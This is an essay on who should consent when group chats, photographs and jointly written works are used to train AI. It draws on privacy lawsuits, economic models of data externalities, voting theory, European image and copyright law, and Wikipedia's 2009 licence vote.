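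Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter go ahead in August 2026. They include claims under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy act and Illinois's law on biometric data, according to *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (MLex, 2026). Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones, with permission to amend them. Some plaintiffs also failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings, according to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026).

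Training was central to this decision. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs could argue that Otter was an eavesdropper because they plausibly alleged that it used their conversations for its own purposes, including developing models. At this stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true, so the ruling does not establish that Otter broke the law. Still, it suggests that a host's consent may be enough for a tool that only takes notes for the host, but not for a company that also trains on the meeting.

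The suit against Granola, filed in July 2026, could weaken the one-party rule more directly. Granola captures sound from the user's own computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. The plaintiff alleges that the company advertises this as an advantage. Granola could argue that its customer consented, which is normally enough under the federal rule. But that rule has an exception for recordings made to commit a separate crime or tort, and the plaintiff argues that breaking California's all-party law triggers it. If the court agrees, a state's unanimity rule could also defeat the federal single-consent defence. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* considers Granola's position on notice worse than that of Otter, whose bot at least appears in the meeting.

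Bleicher and Landis describe two more cases. In one, the plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and was told that the call would be recorded. She alleges that nobody told her that an AI company, SoundHound, was on the other end and would keep the conversation to improve its models. If she is right that the warning was inadequate, consent to a recording does not extend to training. In the other, users objected to Google's Gemini assistant analysing their email, chats and meetings by default. A judge dismissed their complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed or any concrete harm. They have since amended it. Holland & Knight (2026) observed in May that courts have ruled both ways in this area.

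The claims also extend beyond conversations to video. Plaintiffs suing Meta over its smart glasses have added a class of people whom wearers filmed, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. These bystanders allege that they never agreed to be filmed or to let Meta use the videos for training.

### What one person's yes costs the others

One person's consent can harm others even when nobody breaks a recording law. *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people's willingness to disclose facts about themselves lets companies infer the same facts about everyone who resembles them. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the retailer Target had studied the purchases of women who disclosed their pregnancies by signing up for its baby registry, and used the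 pattern to identify other pregnant customers. Those customers had no chance to refuse, because Target could infer their pregnancies without asking them.

This is a serious objection to relying on individual consent, but no consent rule for a single group would meet it. If strangers' data is enough to predict that Dan is looking for work, a unanimous vote among five friends does little to protect him from that prediction. Such a vote could protect what he wrote. The single-consent rule fails to protect even that, because Ana's yes hands over Dan's own words. This objection to the rule in a group chat is simpler than Barocas and Nissenbaum's.

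*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how these externalities affect prices. A company buys data to predict something about each person, and each person's data also helps it predict the others. A person will sell if the price covers the additional privacy they lose by selling. The more the company can already learn about them from other people's data, the less additional privacy they lose, so the price falls.

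Suppose a developer would pay up to $100 for complete information about each of two people, Ana and Dan. Ana values her privacy at $50 and Dan values his at $300. If their data were unrelated, Ana would sell, Dan would not, and both would be content. But if the relevant facts about them have a correlation of 0.9, then in the model one person's data removes 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the uncertainty about the other.

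| | Ana | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Value of full privacy | $50 | $300 |
| Share the other's data already reveals | 81% | 81% |
| Price that now persuades them to sell | $9.50 | $57 |

If Dan expects Ana to sell, refusing protects only the remaining 19 per cent of his privacy, which he values at $57. Likewise, if Ana expects Dan to sell, refusing protects only $9.50 of the $50 she places on her privacy. The developer can buy both sets of data for $66.50 and gain information worth $200 to it. Ana and Dan lose privacy that they value at $350, so the three together are $150 worse off than if nobody had sold. An observer who saw Dan accept $57 might conclude that he cared little about privacy, but he accepted that price because he expected Ana's sale to take away most of his privacy anyway.

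If Dan had valued his privacy at less than $100, the sale in this example would have created more value than it destroyed, although the low price would still have given the developer almost all of the gain. The model also assumes that people know what others are selling and can judge what it reveals, which few users can. But the effect is stronger with a whole chat than in the example. Once Ana hands over the file, the developer has every message, so Dan's refusal protects nothing and the developer has no reason to pay for his copy. A developer that needs only one person's consent can also ask whichever friend minds least.

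Acemoglu and colleagues consider a remedy in which a trusted intermediary transforms the data before sale so that each person's contribution reveals nothing about the others. For a chat, this would have the same problem as deleting Dan's messages and leaving the replies.

### Consent that depends on other people's settings

Lovato and colleagues propose a rule between individual and group consent. Under "distributed consent", a person shares data only with contacts whose own privacy settings are strict enough. Their model of a social network has three settings:

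- At level 0, the default, users share with all their friends, and outside apps can access their accounts.
- At level 1, they share with all their friends but block outside apps.
- At level 2, which is distributed consent, they also block outside apps and share only with friends at level 1 or 2.

The researchers simulated these settings on Facebook friendship networks from 95 American colleges, recorded in 2005. They assumed that two-thirds of users stayed at level 0, and varied how the rest divided between levels 1 and 2. An outside observer took control of 1 per cent of the level 0 accounts. It could see everything those accounts received and infer information about people one step further away. When nobody used level 2, this exposed 90 to 100 per cent of users.

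Level 2 made little difference when only a few people adopted it. Suppose Dan is at level 2 and shares with Ben, who is at level 1. Ben shares with Chloe, whose account the observer controls. The observer sees Ben's data through Chloe and can then infer Dan's through Ben. If Ben moves to level 2, he stops sharing with Chloe and the path closes. Once about one user in five had adopted level 2, enough of these paths closed for exposure to drop sharply. When the entire privacy-minded third adopted it, nearly half of all accounts escaped observation, including some at the lower levels.

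Protection was much harder to achieve across two platforms. If people chose their settings separately on each, the observer could reach them through the platform with the weaker setting. Protection improved substantially only when about 90 per cent of level 2 users kept the same setting on both.

The simulation assigned settings at random and assumed that everyone shares similar amounts of data and is equally easy to attack. It also modelled a spying app, while a developer with an opt-out default may have permission from most accounts, far more than 1 per cent. However, a developer that trains only on what consenting accounts contain does not make the second step of inference. Level 2 completely protects its users against an observer limited to one step, however many accounts the observer can see.

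People who choose that protection share with fewer of their friends. When a third of users in the simulation adopted level 2, each stopped sharing with the two-thirds of their friends who had kept the default, which cut data flow by 22 per cent (1/3 × 2/3). In the group chat, Dan's messages would no longer reach Ana if she allowed training. The friends would have to agree on a setting or continue with some of them unable to read the others' replies. Lovato and colleagues acknowledge that the rule still treats choices as fundamentally individual, and that it cannot stop a friend from gathering information about Dan and passing it on.

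## When everyone must agree

Ana cannot hand over Dan's words by herself if the developer needs his permission as well as hers. The unanimity rule gives Dan that protection, and it gives every other party the same veto. California's law on recording confidential calls already works this way. For shared data in general, the main argument for the rule is short:

1. Using what concerns a person requires that person's permission.
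2. Other people cannot give that permission for them.
3. Shared data concerns every party.
4. Therefore, using shared data requires every party's permission.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows no matter how many people are on the other side. For example, a hundred people cannot vote to open one person's diary. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock also started from unanimity, but they weighed it against the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which this argument leaves out.

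### Testing the premises

The claim that using anything that concerns a person requires their permission is too broad as worded. A journalist can report a minister's expenses without asking the minister, and a daughter can write about her own childhood. European data protection law gives companies six grounds for using personal data, and consent is only one of them. The claim is much more plausible when someone uses private material for a purpose its author did not expect, as is the case with training AI on most group chats.

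Even then, a slight mention doesn't seem enough to justify a veto. A 1907 German statute, still partly in force, requires a person's consent before anyone distributes or displays their picture, but it exempts pictures in which people are incidental to a landscape or other place. Courts ask, roughly, whether the person could be removed without changing what the picture is about. A similar test would give Farid a vote over the long discussion of his illness but not over "Farid says hi".

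Short mentions can still do harm. One message saying that Farid was back at the clinic may reveal more than a hundred messages about football. The German statute withdraws the exemption when publication would injure the person's legitimate interests, and a threshold for shared data would need a similar exception.

Dan can authorise someone else to give his permission. If he asks Chloe to answer for him while he travels, her yes counts because he chose her, and he can limit or end her authority. Parents can answer for young children without being chosen, because the children can't answer for themselves and the parents have a duty to act in their interest. Neither reason gives Ana authority over Dan, who is an adult the developer can reach by phone. The premise therefore needs to be narrower, requiring permission from the person or from someone with authority to act for them. This still rules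 out the single-consent rule wherever the parties are adults the developer can reach.

Shared data concerns every party by definition, but unanimous consent quickly becomes harder to get as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all of them agree 59 per cent of the time in a group of five (0.9⁵), 12 per cent in a group of twenty (0.9²⁰) and less than 0.003 per cent in a group of a hundred. Friends who think alike would agree more often than this, but in a large group a unanimity rule still comes close to a ban, even when nearly everybody is willing.

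### What the veto costs the willing

Ana wrote "So sorry about the job, Dan" and wants to give that message to a developer. Under unanimity she cannot share even her own sentence without Dan's agreement. The permission argument makes her consent necessary but never sufficient, so it gives no weight to the idea that made the single-consent rule attractive, that the conversation is part of her life too.

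A defender of the veto can reply that a developer who trains on the chat against Dan's wishes takes something from him, while one who ignores Ana's offer takes nothing from her. This reply is persuasive for ordinary training, because one chat changes a model very little and Ana can still write something new about her own life. It is much weaker when the willing party has a lot at stake. For example, someone who has received threats may want to give the whole exchange to researchers building a tool to detect abuse, and unanimity would let the person who sent the threats refuse.

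Unanimity also favours no over yes. A voting rule is neutral if swapping every yes and no always reverses the result. Unanimity is not neutral, because it forbids the use both when four friends say yes and one says no, and when four say no and one says yes. The single-consent rule permits the use in both cases, so it favours yes.

Defenders can accept this. When a patient refuses surgery, a brother's consent doesn't create a tie for the surgeon to break. A refusal should outweigh consent when the use would wrong the person who refuses. Training adds a second reason, since wrongly including data is much harder to correct than wrongly leaving it out. But that reason depends on how large and permanent the possible loss is, so it is weaker when the data is trivial or delay is harmful. For example, if Eva dies before the friends change their minds, their refusal may become permanent too.

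The bias would also shape what a model learns. If each person again had a 90 per cent chance of saying yes, 81 per cent of two-person chats would pass but only 12 per cent of twenty-person chats. A developer that followed the rule strictly would collect many conversations between couples and very few from sports clubs or parents' groups. Those few would come from groups whose members agree with each other.

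### Able and Infirm

The philosopher G. A. Cohen found a deeper problem with universal vetoes while arguing about property. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, had defended the idea that people own themselves, so nobody may force them to work for others. In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), Cohen asked whether an egalitarian could accept self-ownership and still prevent great inequality. One way would be for everyone to own the outside world jointly, with an equal say over its use.

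Cohen's *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality: Part II* (1986) tests this with two people. Able can produce food and other goods if he has land to work on. Infirm can produce nothing. Each owns himself, and they own everything else together, so neither may use the land without the other's agreement. Both are rational and care only about themselves, and Able cannot simply wait for Infirm to die. What happens depends on how much Able can produce:

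- If he cannot keep even one person alive, both die.
- If he can keep one person alive but not two, Infirm lets him work, since refusing would gain Infirm nothing. Able lives and Infirm dies.
- If he can produce exactly enough for two, Infirm agrees only on condition that he is fed, and both survive.
- If he can produce a fixed surplus, they bargain over how to divide it.
- If he can also choose the size of the surplus, they bargain over both the amount and the division.

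In the last two cases, Cohen argued, Able's talent does not win him a larger share, because production requires Infirm's permission as well as Able's labour. Able can ask for extra only to make up for the unpleasantness of the work. Joint ownership therefore seems to produce equality without forcing Able to help anyone.

But it does so by leaving Able's ownership of himself without practical effect. People need land, tools or at least a place to stand for almost anything they do. If they need everyone's permission to use these, Cohen wrote, "they can do nothing without communal authorization". Able owns his strength and skill in name, but Infirm decides whether he may use them.

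Cohen accepted this result and used it against Nozick, whose propertyless worker also cannot act without permission, in that case from a capitalist. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply, objects that the two situations become less alike as the population grows, because each additional employer might hire the worker, while each additional joint owner can refuse Able. The paper also repeats Tom Palmer's objection that Able could win a larger share by threatening not to work. *Self- and world-ownership* (1998) defends Cohen against Palmer and two other critics, arguing that they misunderstood the purpose of the example. Cohen and the libertarian reply agree that people have little real control over their own powers when others can veto their use of everything they need, and for shared data this matters more than the dispute over Able's share.

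Ana is in Able's position when her messages make sense only as part of the chat. They are hers, but she cannot license them unless Dan agrees. Three differences make her situation less severe, or at least less clear-cut, than Able's.

Unlike Able, who needs permission for everything, Ana needs it for only one use of the chat. She can still reread it, tell her sister about it and write a memoir. The more uses the veto covers, the closer her situation is to Able's. If it covered retelling and quoting, nobody could describe their own life without the consent of everyone in it. This is a good reason to require unanimity only for particular uses, such as training or sale, rather than for every use of the record.

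Dan's claim is also stronger than Infirm's, because his veto protects something of his own. Infirm has no part in what Able makes, but Dan wrote a fifth of the messages and some of the others are about him. A veto would be harder to justify for a member who joined the chat but never wrote in it and was never mentioned.

The third difference makes the veto more obstructive for data. Able and Infirm both die if they fail to agree, so each has a powerful reason to settle. The five friends' lives go on as before without an agreement, so Dan has no particular reason to reconsider unless he is using his refusal to raise the price.

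### Family photographs

On paper, German law already comes close to requiring unanimity for family photographs. If a grandmother photographs ten relatives at a birthday party and wants to give the picture to a developer, a 1907 statute gives each recognisable relative the right to refuse its distribution. The statute has no rule for groups, but because the picture cannot be divided, each of them in effect has a veto. It is less certain whether the statute covers a developer that trains on the picture without showing it to anyone.

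French criminal law presumes that people consent to a picture if someone takes it openly and they could have objected but did not. This is unanimity with an opt-out default, and it makes sense for people in front of a camera, who can turn away. The presumption covers the taking of the picture, and it would be a stretch to read it as agreement to every later use.

Children's pictures have produced more disputes, because the decision belongs to two parents, who may be separated. France amended its civil code to address this with *Loi no 2024-120 du 19 février 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024). The law requires parents to protect their child's image rights together and to involve the child according to age and maturity. If they disagree, a judge can forbid one parent from publishing anything about the child without the other's permission.

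French law requires both parents to agree only on decisions beyond everyday matters. The Ministère de la justice's *Circulaire de présentation des dispositions issues de la loi n° 2024-120* (2024), guidance for courts and prosecutors, explains that each parent may act alone in everyday matters, and that outsiders acting in good faith may assume the other parent agrees. In 2015 the appeal court in Versailles treated posting a child's photographs on Facebook as a decision that needs both parents. Training is at least as hard to undo as a Facebook post, so a developer that treats it as an everyday decision and accepts one parent's consent would be in a weak legal position.

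German courts have reached similar results. In a ruling published in the family-law journal ZKJ (2022), the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court considered a case where a father's new partner had used pictures of his daughters on social media to promote her business, with his consent but not the mother's. The court held that both parents had to consent, and gave the mother sole authority to decide whether to take action. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, advises people to get the consent of all a child's guardians before sharing a photograph, even by messenger.

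In May 2020 a Dutch court in Gelderland ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest, or pay €50 for each day she delayed, up to €1,000. Data protection law exempts purely household activity, but she had not shown that only family could see the pictures. The children were under 16, so she needed their legal representatives' consent, and their mother had asked her several times to take the pictures down.

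Breaking the rule may carry little penalty, though. The law firm Härting describes a case at the Arnsberg Regional Court in which holiday photographs of partly undressed children had stayed in a public Facebook folder for years without both parents' consent. In December 2021 the court refused the children compensation because it did not consider the person responsible to be seriously at fault. A veto will do little to restrain a company collecting millions of pictures if people discover the breach only afterwards and receive no damages.

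These family rules differ from the bare permission argument because a court can settle disagreements. In France either parent or the public prosecutor can bring the dispute to a family judge, and any third party can alert the prosecutor. In Germany the family court can hand the decision to one parent. The judge decides based on what is good for the child, not by counting votes. The parents must decide jointly but, unlike the five friends, they have a way to resolve a deadlock.

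### When the child grows up

A parent consents on the child's behalf, and the child may later want to withdraw that consent. Under European data protection law anyone can withdraw consent at any time, and BzKJ (2021), the German federal agency for protecting children in the media, notes that this includes children once they have legal capacity. They can also ask for deletion. If a company ignores a request to delete a minor's data, the French law lets the data protection authority go to an urgent-applications judge without having to show that the harm is serious and immediate.

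American law can make consent much harder to revoke. In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court held that the actor Brooke Shields could not revoke the unrestricted consent her mother had signed for photographs that Garry Gross took when she was ten. The judges in the majority thought people who deal with children need to be able to rely on a parent's signature.

In AI training, the European right to withdraw consent may not give a grown child much more than Shields got. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, and regulators' guidance treats a parent's consent as valid until the child acts. A woman whose parents consented when she was five can withdraw at eighteen and keep her pictures out of future models, but not out of those trained in the previous thirteen years.

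There is a strong case for counting a young child in a photograph as a party who has not answered, and for treating her silence as a no to AI training. The photograph will still exist when she is eighteen and can decide for herself. The same policy would be absurd for the family album, because her parents could not show a picture to a friend until she turned eighteen, so here too the veto should depend on the use.

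### Four rules for joint authors

Lawmakers were dividing control of a single work among several people long before AI training existed. Suppose Ana and Dan write a story together, and their contributions can't be separated. Ana wants to license it to an AI developer, but Dan refuses.

| Country | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Copyright Act, section 201(a), with case law | Ana can grant a non-exclusive licence but must share the profit with Dan |
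| United Kingdom | Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 173(2) | Dan's refusal blocks the licence |
| Germany | Copyright Act, section 8(2) | Dan's refusal blocks the licence unless it is contrary to good faith |
| France | Intellectual Property Code, article L113-3 | The authors must act by agreement, and a civil court decides if they cannot |

The American copyright statute provides only that joint authors co-own the copyright. Courts have treated them like co-owners of land, each of whom can use the property. If one author grants a developer a non-exclusive licence to train on a story, the other can license it to a rival developer but cannot keep it out of training. An exclusive licence would need both authors' agreement, since it counts as a transfer of ownership. The rule suits authors who disagree about money much better than authors who disagree about whether to license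 the work at all.

British law has the strictest veto of the four. When several people own a copyright, section 173(2) requires a licence from all of them, with no exception for an unreasonable refusal.

These rules cover fewer group chats than one might expect. German law, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation, counts people as joint authors only if they cannot exploit their shares separately, and British law similarly requires that their contributions not be distinct. Most chat messages have one identifiable author, who can license them alone. Copyright law therefore requires a joint decision only where contributions cannot be separated, an approach similar to the one OpenStreetMap took with its map. Where a copyright exception lets developers train without a licence, none of the four rules applies.

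The German rule is the most useful model for shared data because it limits the veto without abolishing it. Publishing, exploiting or altering a joint work requires every author's consent, but Dan may not refuse Ana "contrary to the principles of good faith". If he does, Ana can sue for his consent, and the court weighs his reasons against her interests. If she wins, the final judgment replaces his consent. Dan would probably win if he objected that the story drew on his divorce or that he did not want his prose imitated, but he would probably lose if he refused out of spite after a quarrel.

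A good-faith limit would meet several of the objections to unanimity in the chat. The sender of threats could not use a veto to keep them from researchers, and a member who had contributed nothing could not refuse out of mere stubbornness. But while an author in a copyright dispute can usually explain a refusal without embarrassment, a member of the chat may not be able to. Dan may want the chat kept private because of one message that he hopes everyone has forgotten, and he would have to draw attention to it to defend his refusal. A court could spare him by accepting personal reasons without proof and examining only financial ones, but anyone holding out for money would then have a strong incentive to claim a personal reason.

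## Majority rule and how large a majority to require

If the friends decide by majority, Dan can vote no without explaining why, but the developer gets the chat because Ana, Ben and Chloe vote yes. Clubs and parliaments routinely decide this way, and two mathematical results suggest that they have good reason to. Both results assume that a mistaken yes is no worse than a mistaken no, which is doubtful for AI training. Without that assumption, one can work out how large a majority a group should require.

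### The case for half

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group chooses between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, however people vote.
- It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
- It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if everyone changes sides.
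- It responds to each vote, so if an option is tied or winning and one more person moves towards it, that option wins.

The proof is short. Since the rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, they are still equal after everyone changes sides, so a rule that treats the options alike must produce a tie. One more vote for yes must then make yes win, and further yes votes cannot undo that.

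Every other rule breaks at least one condition. Unanimity favours no, and the single-consent rule favours yes. A rule that counts only the uploader's answer treats voters unequally. A rule that requires three quarters for either option, and otherwise declares a tie, meets the first three conditions but fails the last, because the tie usually remains when one person changes their mind.

A consent rule has to resolve ties, because the developer either trains on the chat or does not. If consent requires more than half the votes, a tie counts as a no, so majority rule slightly favours refusal when the number of voters is even.

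Two of May's conditions are open to question for shared data. Treating voters alike gives Dan, who wrote a fifth of the messages, the same say as a member who wrote none. Treating the options alike ignores how much harder it is to correct a mistaken yes than a mistaken no.

In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), the political scientist Douglas Rae asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. He compared rules by how often a member would lose, meaning that the member supports a proposal the group rejects or opposes one it accepts. He concluded that simple majority rule gives a typical member the lowest chance of losing, and Taylor proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969). The result assumes that members vote independently and do not know what they will want in future.

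Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have a smaller chat of their own, and each independently says yes or no to a request with probability one half. Under majority rule, Ana loses only if both of the others disagree with her, so her chance of losing is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under unanimity, she loses only if she says yes and at least one of the others says no, so her chance is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Under the single-consent rule, she loses only if she says no and at least one of the others says yes, so her chance is also 3/8.

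| Consent rule | Ana says yes, use forbidden | Ana says no, use permitted | Ana's total chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-consent | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Majority | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Unanimity | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Majority rule does best because siding with the larger group disappoints the fewest people in each vote, and therefore on average over many votes. The result doesn't depend on each friend having a one-half chance of saying yes. If the chance were 90 per cent, Ana would lose 9 per cent of the time under majority rule, 9.9 per cent under the single-consent rule and 17.1 per cent under unanimity.

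This comparison counts every loss as equally bad. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, studied people who don't yet know what they will want or how strongly they will want it. Majority rule was often the best rule to choose in advance, but in some cases where members' preferences were correlated, as friends' preferences usually are, another rule was better for everyone. They also assumed that neither option tended to matter more than the other, which a group deciding about its private messages cannot take for granted.

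### When a mistaken yes costs more

Suppose that Ana minds an unwanted use five times as much as a missed opportunity. With the chances in the table, her expected loss is 1/8 + (5 × 1/8) = 0.75 under majority rule, 3/8 = 0.375 under unanimity and 5 × 3/8 = 1.875 under the single-consent rule. Unanimity is now the best rule for her, although she still gets her way less often under it than under majority rule.

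The same reasoning gives a quota for a group of any size. Let *n* people vote, of whom *y* say yes. If the use goes ahead, each supporter gains *G* and each objector loses *L*. Permitting the use raises the group's total when the supporters' gains exceed the objectors' losses:

*yG* > (*n* − *y*)*L*

Moving the *y* terms to one side and dividing by *n* gives the share of yes votes required:

*y*/*n* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

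If an objector loses as much as a supporter gains, the threshold is one half, which is majority rule. If an objector loses five times as much, the threshold is 5/6.

| Objector's loss compared with supporter's gain | Yes share must exceed | Votes needed among 5 | Votes needed among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 3 | 151 |
| 3 times | 3/4 | 4 | 226 |
| 5 times | 5/6 | 5 | 251 |
| 99 times | 99/100 | 5 | 298 |

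Five friends and a club of 300 can therefore weigh the same harm in the same way and end up with different rules. If an objector loses five times what a supporter gains, all five friends must agree, because four supporters' gains would not cover one objector's loss. The club can proceed despite up to 49 objections. In general, the formula requires unanimity in a group of *n* people when an objector's loss is at least *n* − 1 times a supporter's gain, which is 4 times for the friends and 299 times for the club.

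A group that picks a quota without doing this calculation is still guessing at the stakes. A three-quarters rule makes sense if an unwanted use hurts about three times as much as a permitted one helps. That quota may be too high for a chat full of football jokes, but it is probably far too low for Dan's news about his job, because Ana gains almost nothing from one more chat in a training set.

The formula includes only gains and losses within the group. If the data were genomes for medical research, including the benefits to future patients would lower the threshold, and a philosopher who cares about total welfare would have to include them.

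The formula also assumes that everybody votes. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* models large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes effort, so people with more at stake vote at higher rates. Their preferences therefore carry more weight, and simple majority rule produces the highest total welfare. In this model, a two-thirds quota gives the protected side's preferences four times the weight of the other side's, compared with twice under the formula for full turnout. A group that ignores members who don't vote might therefore need a lower quota than the table suggests. But this works only if the people who would mind most know about the vote, and many people in old chats will not.

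### The cost of reaching agreement

The formula leaves out the effort of collecting 251 answers. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) includes that effort by separating two kinds of cost. External costs are what a person expects to suffer from other people's actions. Decision-making costs are the time and trouble of reaching agreement, including the value lost when people fail to agree.

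*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* traces how both costs change as a rule requires more people to agree. External costs are highest when any one person can act for the group. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, everyone would order too many. Ana is in a similar position under the single-consent rule, because she gets whatever the developer offers her while Dan bears part of the cost. As the quota rises, fewer decisions go against any given person, and under unanimity external costs fall to zero because nobody has to accept a decision they expect to harm them.

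Decision-making costs, by contrast, rise with the quota. They rise slowly at first, because a member who makes unreasonable demands is easy to replace, and steeply near unanimity, because no one is replaceable. The best quota minimizes the sum of the two costs.

*The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort, and that the time and effort are the only good reason to accept anything less. Five friends deciding about one chat may need a few minutes of talk, but getting agreement from 300 club members, some of whom have changed their phone numbers, could take time and effort worth more than anything a developer would pay.

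Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about half. They wrote that 51 per cent would not seem much better than 49 unless one of the cost curves bends sharply in the middle. They thought the right quota depends on what a decision can do to people. Where it can take away rights that people already have, they expected a rational person to want something close to unanimity, or to prefer that the group make no collective decision at all. Their example is a landowner who wants an exemption from local building rules. *The Costs of Decision-Making* explains that in some American towns the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block the exemption, so the owners of four fifths must consent, though silence counts as consent. Training on private messages seems to belong in the same category, since it takes away privacy that the members already have.

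### Why the averages may not protect Dan

The arguments for accepting an occasional defeat depend on defeats being spread among the voters. If five people voted at random on ten requests, each would expect to lose about three times under majority rule. But Dan's messages are the ones about losing a job, so he may say no to all ten requests and lose every time. The same could happen to the one relative with a hereditary illness in a family that votes on sharing its genomes. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into groups that form predictable coalitions.

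Repeated votes can make even a rule that treats yes and no alike favour yes, because a developer can ask again after a no, while a yes is permanent. If each vote on the same chat independently has an even chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five votes passes is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 per cent. A group could reduce this effect by agreeing that a refusal stands for several years, or by requiring a larger majority to reopen the question.

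Only Dan knows what *L* is for him, and he also has a reason to exaggerate it. A typical figure for the group can be badly wrong for one person. If 299 club members each gain one unit and one objector loses 1,000, the proposal passes under any quota short of unanimity, while the club's total falls by 701. Some voting methods try to measure how much people mind, not only how many object.

Even if the stakes could be measured perfectly, a favourable total would show only that the others gain more than Dan loses, not that he has agreed. It would not answer the most basic objection, which is that using Dan's words requires his permission. Buchanan and Tullock concede much of this point. They observe that under majority voting the minority must put up with actions it can neither prevent nor claim compensation for, which is how they define an external cost.

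### Agreeing to the rule beforehand

Defenders of majority rule can accept that Dan's permission is necessary and argue that he has already given it. If he joined the chat on the understanding that three quarters of the members could license its messages, he agreed to be bound by votes he might lose. Tennis clubs raise members' fees on this basis. The idea is central to Buchanan and Tullock's theory, in which people choosing a rule do not yet know which side of later votes they will be on. Each can therefore weigh the votes they expect to lose against the effort a lower quota saves, and they may all agree to a rule that requires less than unanimity.

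This is the best argument for majority rule over shared data, but it depends on what people agreed to earlier. Consent to "decisions about the chat" in 2019 was not consent to AI training, which few members would have imagined. People who already know they will be in the minority have no reason to accept the rule, and Farid, who never joined, has not accepted any rule. The five friends did not adopt a voting rule when they started talking. They could adopt one now by unanimous agreement, but Dan would have no reason to agree to a rule for messages he has already written.

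A right to leave would make the agreement fairer, since a member who dislikes the group's decisions could go elsewhere. With shared data, it also matters what a member can take with them. If Dan leaves after losing the vote, his 200 messages stay on the others' phones. If he can withdraw everything that concerns him, including the replies, his right to leave is a veto over those messages. The most a group can offer without bringing back the veto is a chance to leave before writing anything the rule covers. The members should therefore adopt the rule first, state in it that training is one of the uses they may vote on, and apply it only to later messages.

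### Wikipedia's change of licence

In 2009, a vote by some of Wikipedia's volunteers decided the licence for the millions of articles the volunteers had written together. Wikipedia had used the GNU Free Documentation License since 2001. The Free Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes freely reusable software, had written that licence for software manuals. Anyone who reprinted even a short article had to include the full licence, about five printed pages (The Signpost, *GFDL 1.3 released, will allow Wikimedia migration to Creative Commons license*, 2008). A Creative Commons licence offered similar freedoms and required only a link to the licence. Many other wikis already used it, but the two licences were incompatible, so volunteers could not lawfully move text between those sites and Wikipedia.

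OpenStreetMap had to ask each contributor about its new licence because they had not agreed to anything that allowed the change. Wikipedia could change its licence without asking each contributor because they had released their work under version 1.2 of the GNU Free Documentation License "or any later version" that the Free Software Foundation published. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked for a suitable new version, and the Free Software Foundation published version 1.3 in November 2008. Its text, reproduced in SPDX's *GNU Free Documentation License v1.3*, allows the operator of a wiki to republish its contents under the Creative Commons licence if it does so before 1 August 2009. The Free Software Foundation's *GFDL v1.3 FAQ* says that copyright holders should normally make such decisions themselves, but that Wikipedia had too many of them.

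The clause gave this power to the operator and did not mention a vote. The Wikimedia Foundation still chose to hold one, from 12 April to 3 May 2009. Anyone who had made at least 25 edits to a Wikimedia project before 15 March could vote. Phoebe (2009) reports the result in *Licensing vote results announced, resolution passed*.

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 13,242 | 75.8% |
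| Opposed | 1,829 | 10.5% |
| No opinion | 2,391 | 13.7% |

The licence change would have gone back to the community for discussion if it had received less than 50 per cent support. Instead, the Wikimedia Foundation's board approved it unanimously, less than a day after the result was announced. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about 7.2 to 1, so the change benefited voters overall unless opponents lost, on average, more than about 7.2 times what supporters gained. That seems unlikely for a switch between two free licences.

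The result looks weaker once non-voters are counted. Herkko Hietanen, a lawyer who specialises in open licences, put their number in the tens of thousands. If only 20,000 of them counted as opposed, support would fall to about 35 per cent. In *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (2009), he asked how a small part of the community could bind everyone who held rights in the text. The change relied on the "any later version" clause. Hietanen doubted that this was enough, because courts usually read copyright licences narrowly and most European countries have laws against agreements that cover uses unknown when the author signed. In his example, someone publishes a book under the licence in 2003, another person copies a chapter into Wikipedia in 2005, and by 2009 the chapter has a Creative Commons licence that its author may never have heard of.

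Some contributors objected to changing the terms of work they had already given. Roessing, in *Authorship in Wikipedia* (2010), describes an informal poll on the German Wikipedia in which 41 people supported the move and 36 opposed changing the licence of existing material. The poll was small and its voters selected themselves, but it suggests that opposition was stronger in some parts of the project than the overall vote showed. Some photographers also liked the old licence because its five pages of legal text could not be printed on a postcard, so companies rarely used their pictures. When version 1.3 appeared, some of them relabelled their images "1.2 only" to keep them out of the move. This was a form of exit, although it is doubtful whether it could withdraw a permission they had already given for later versions.

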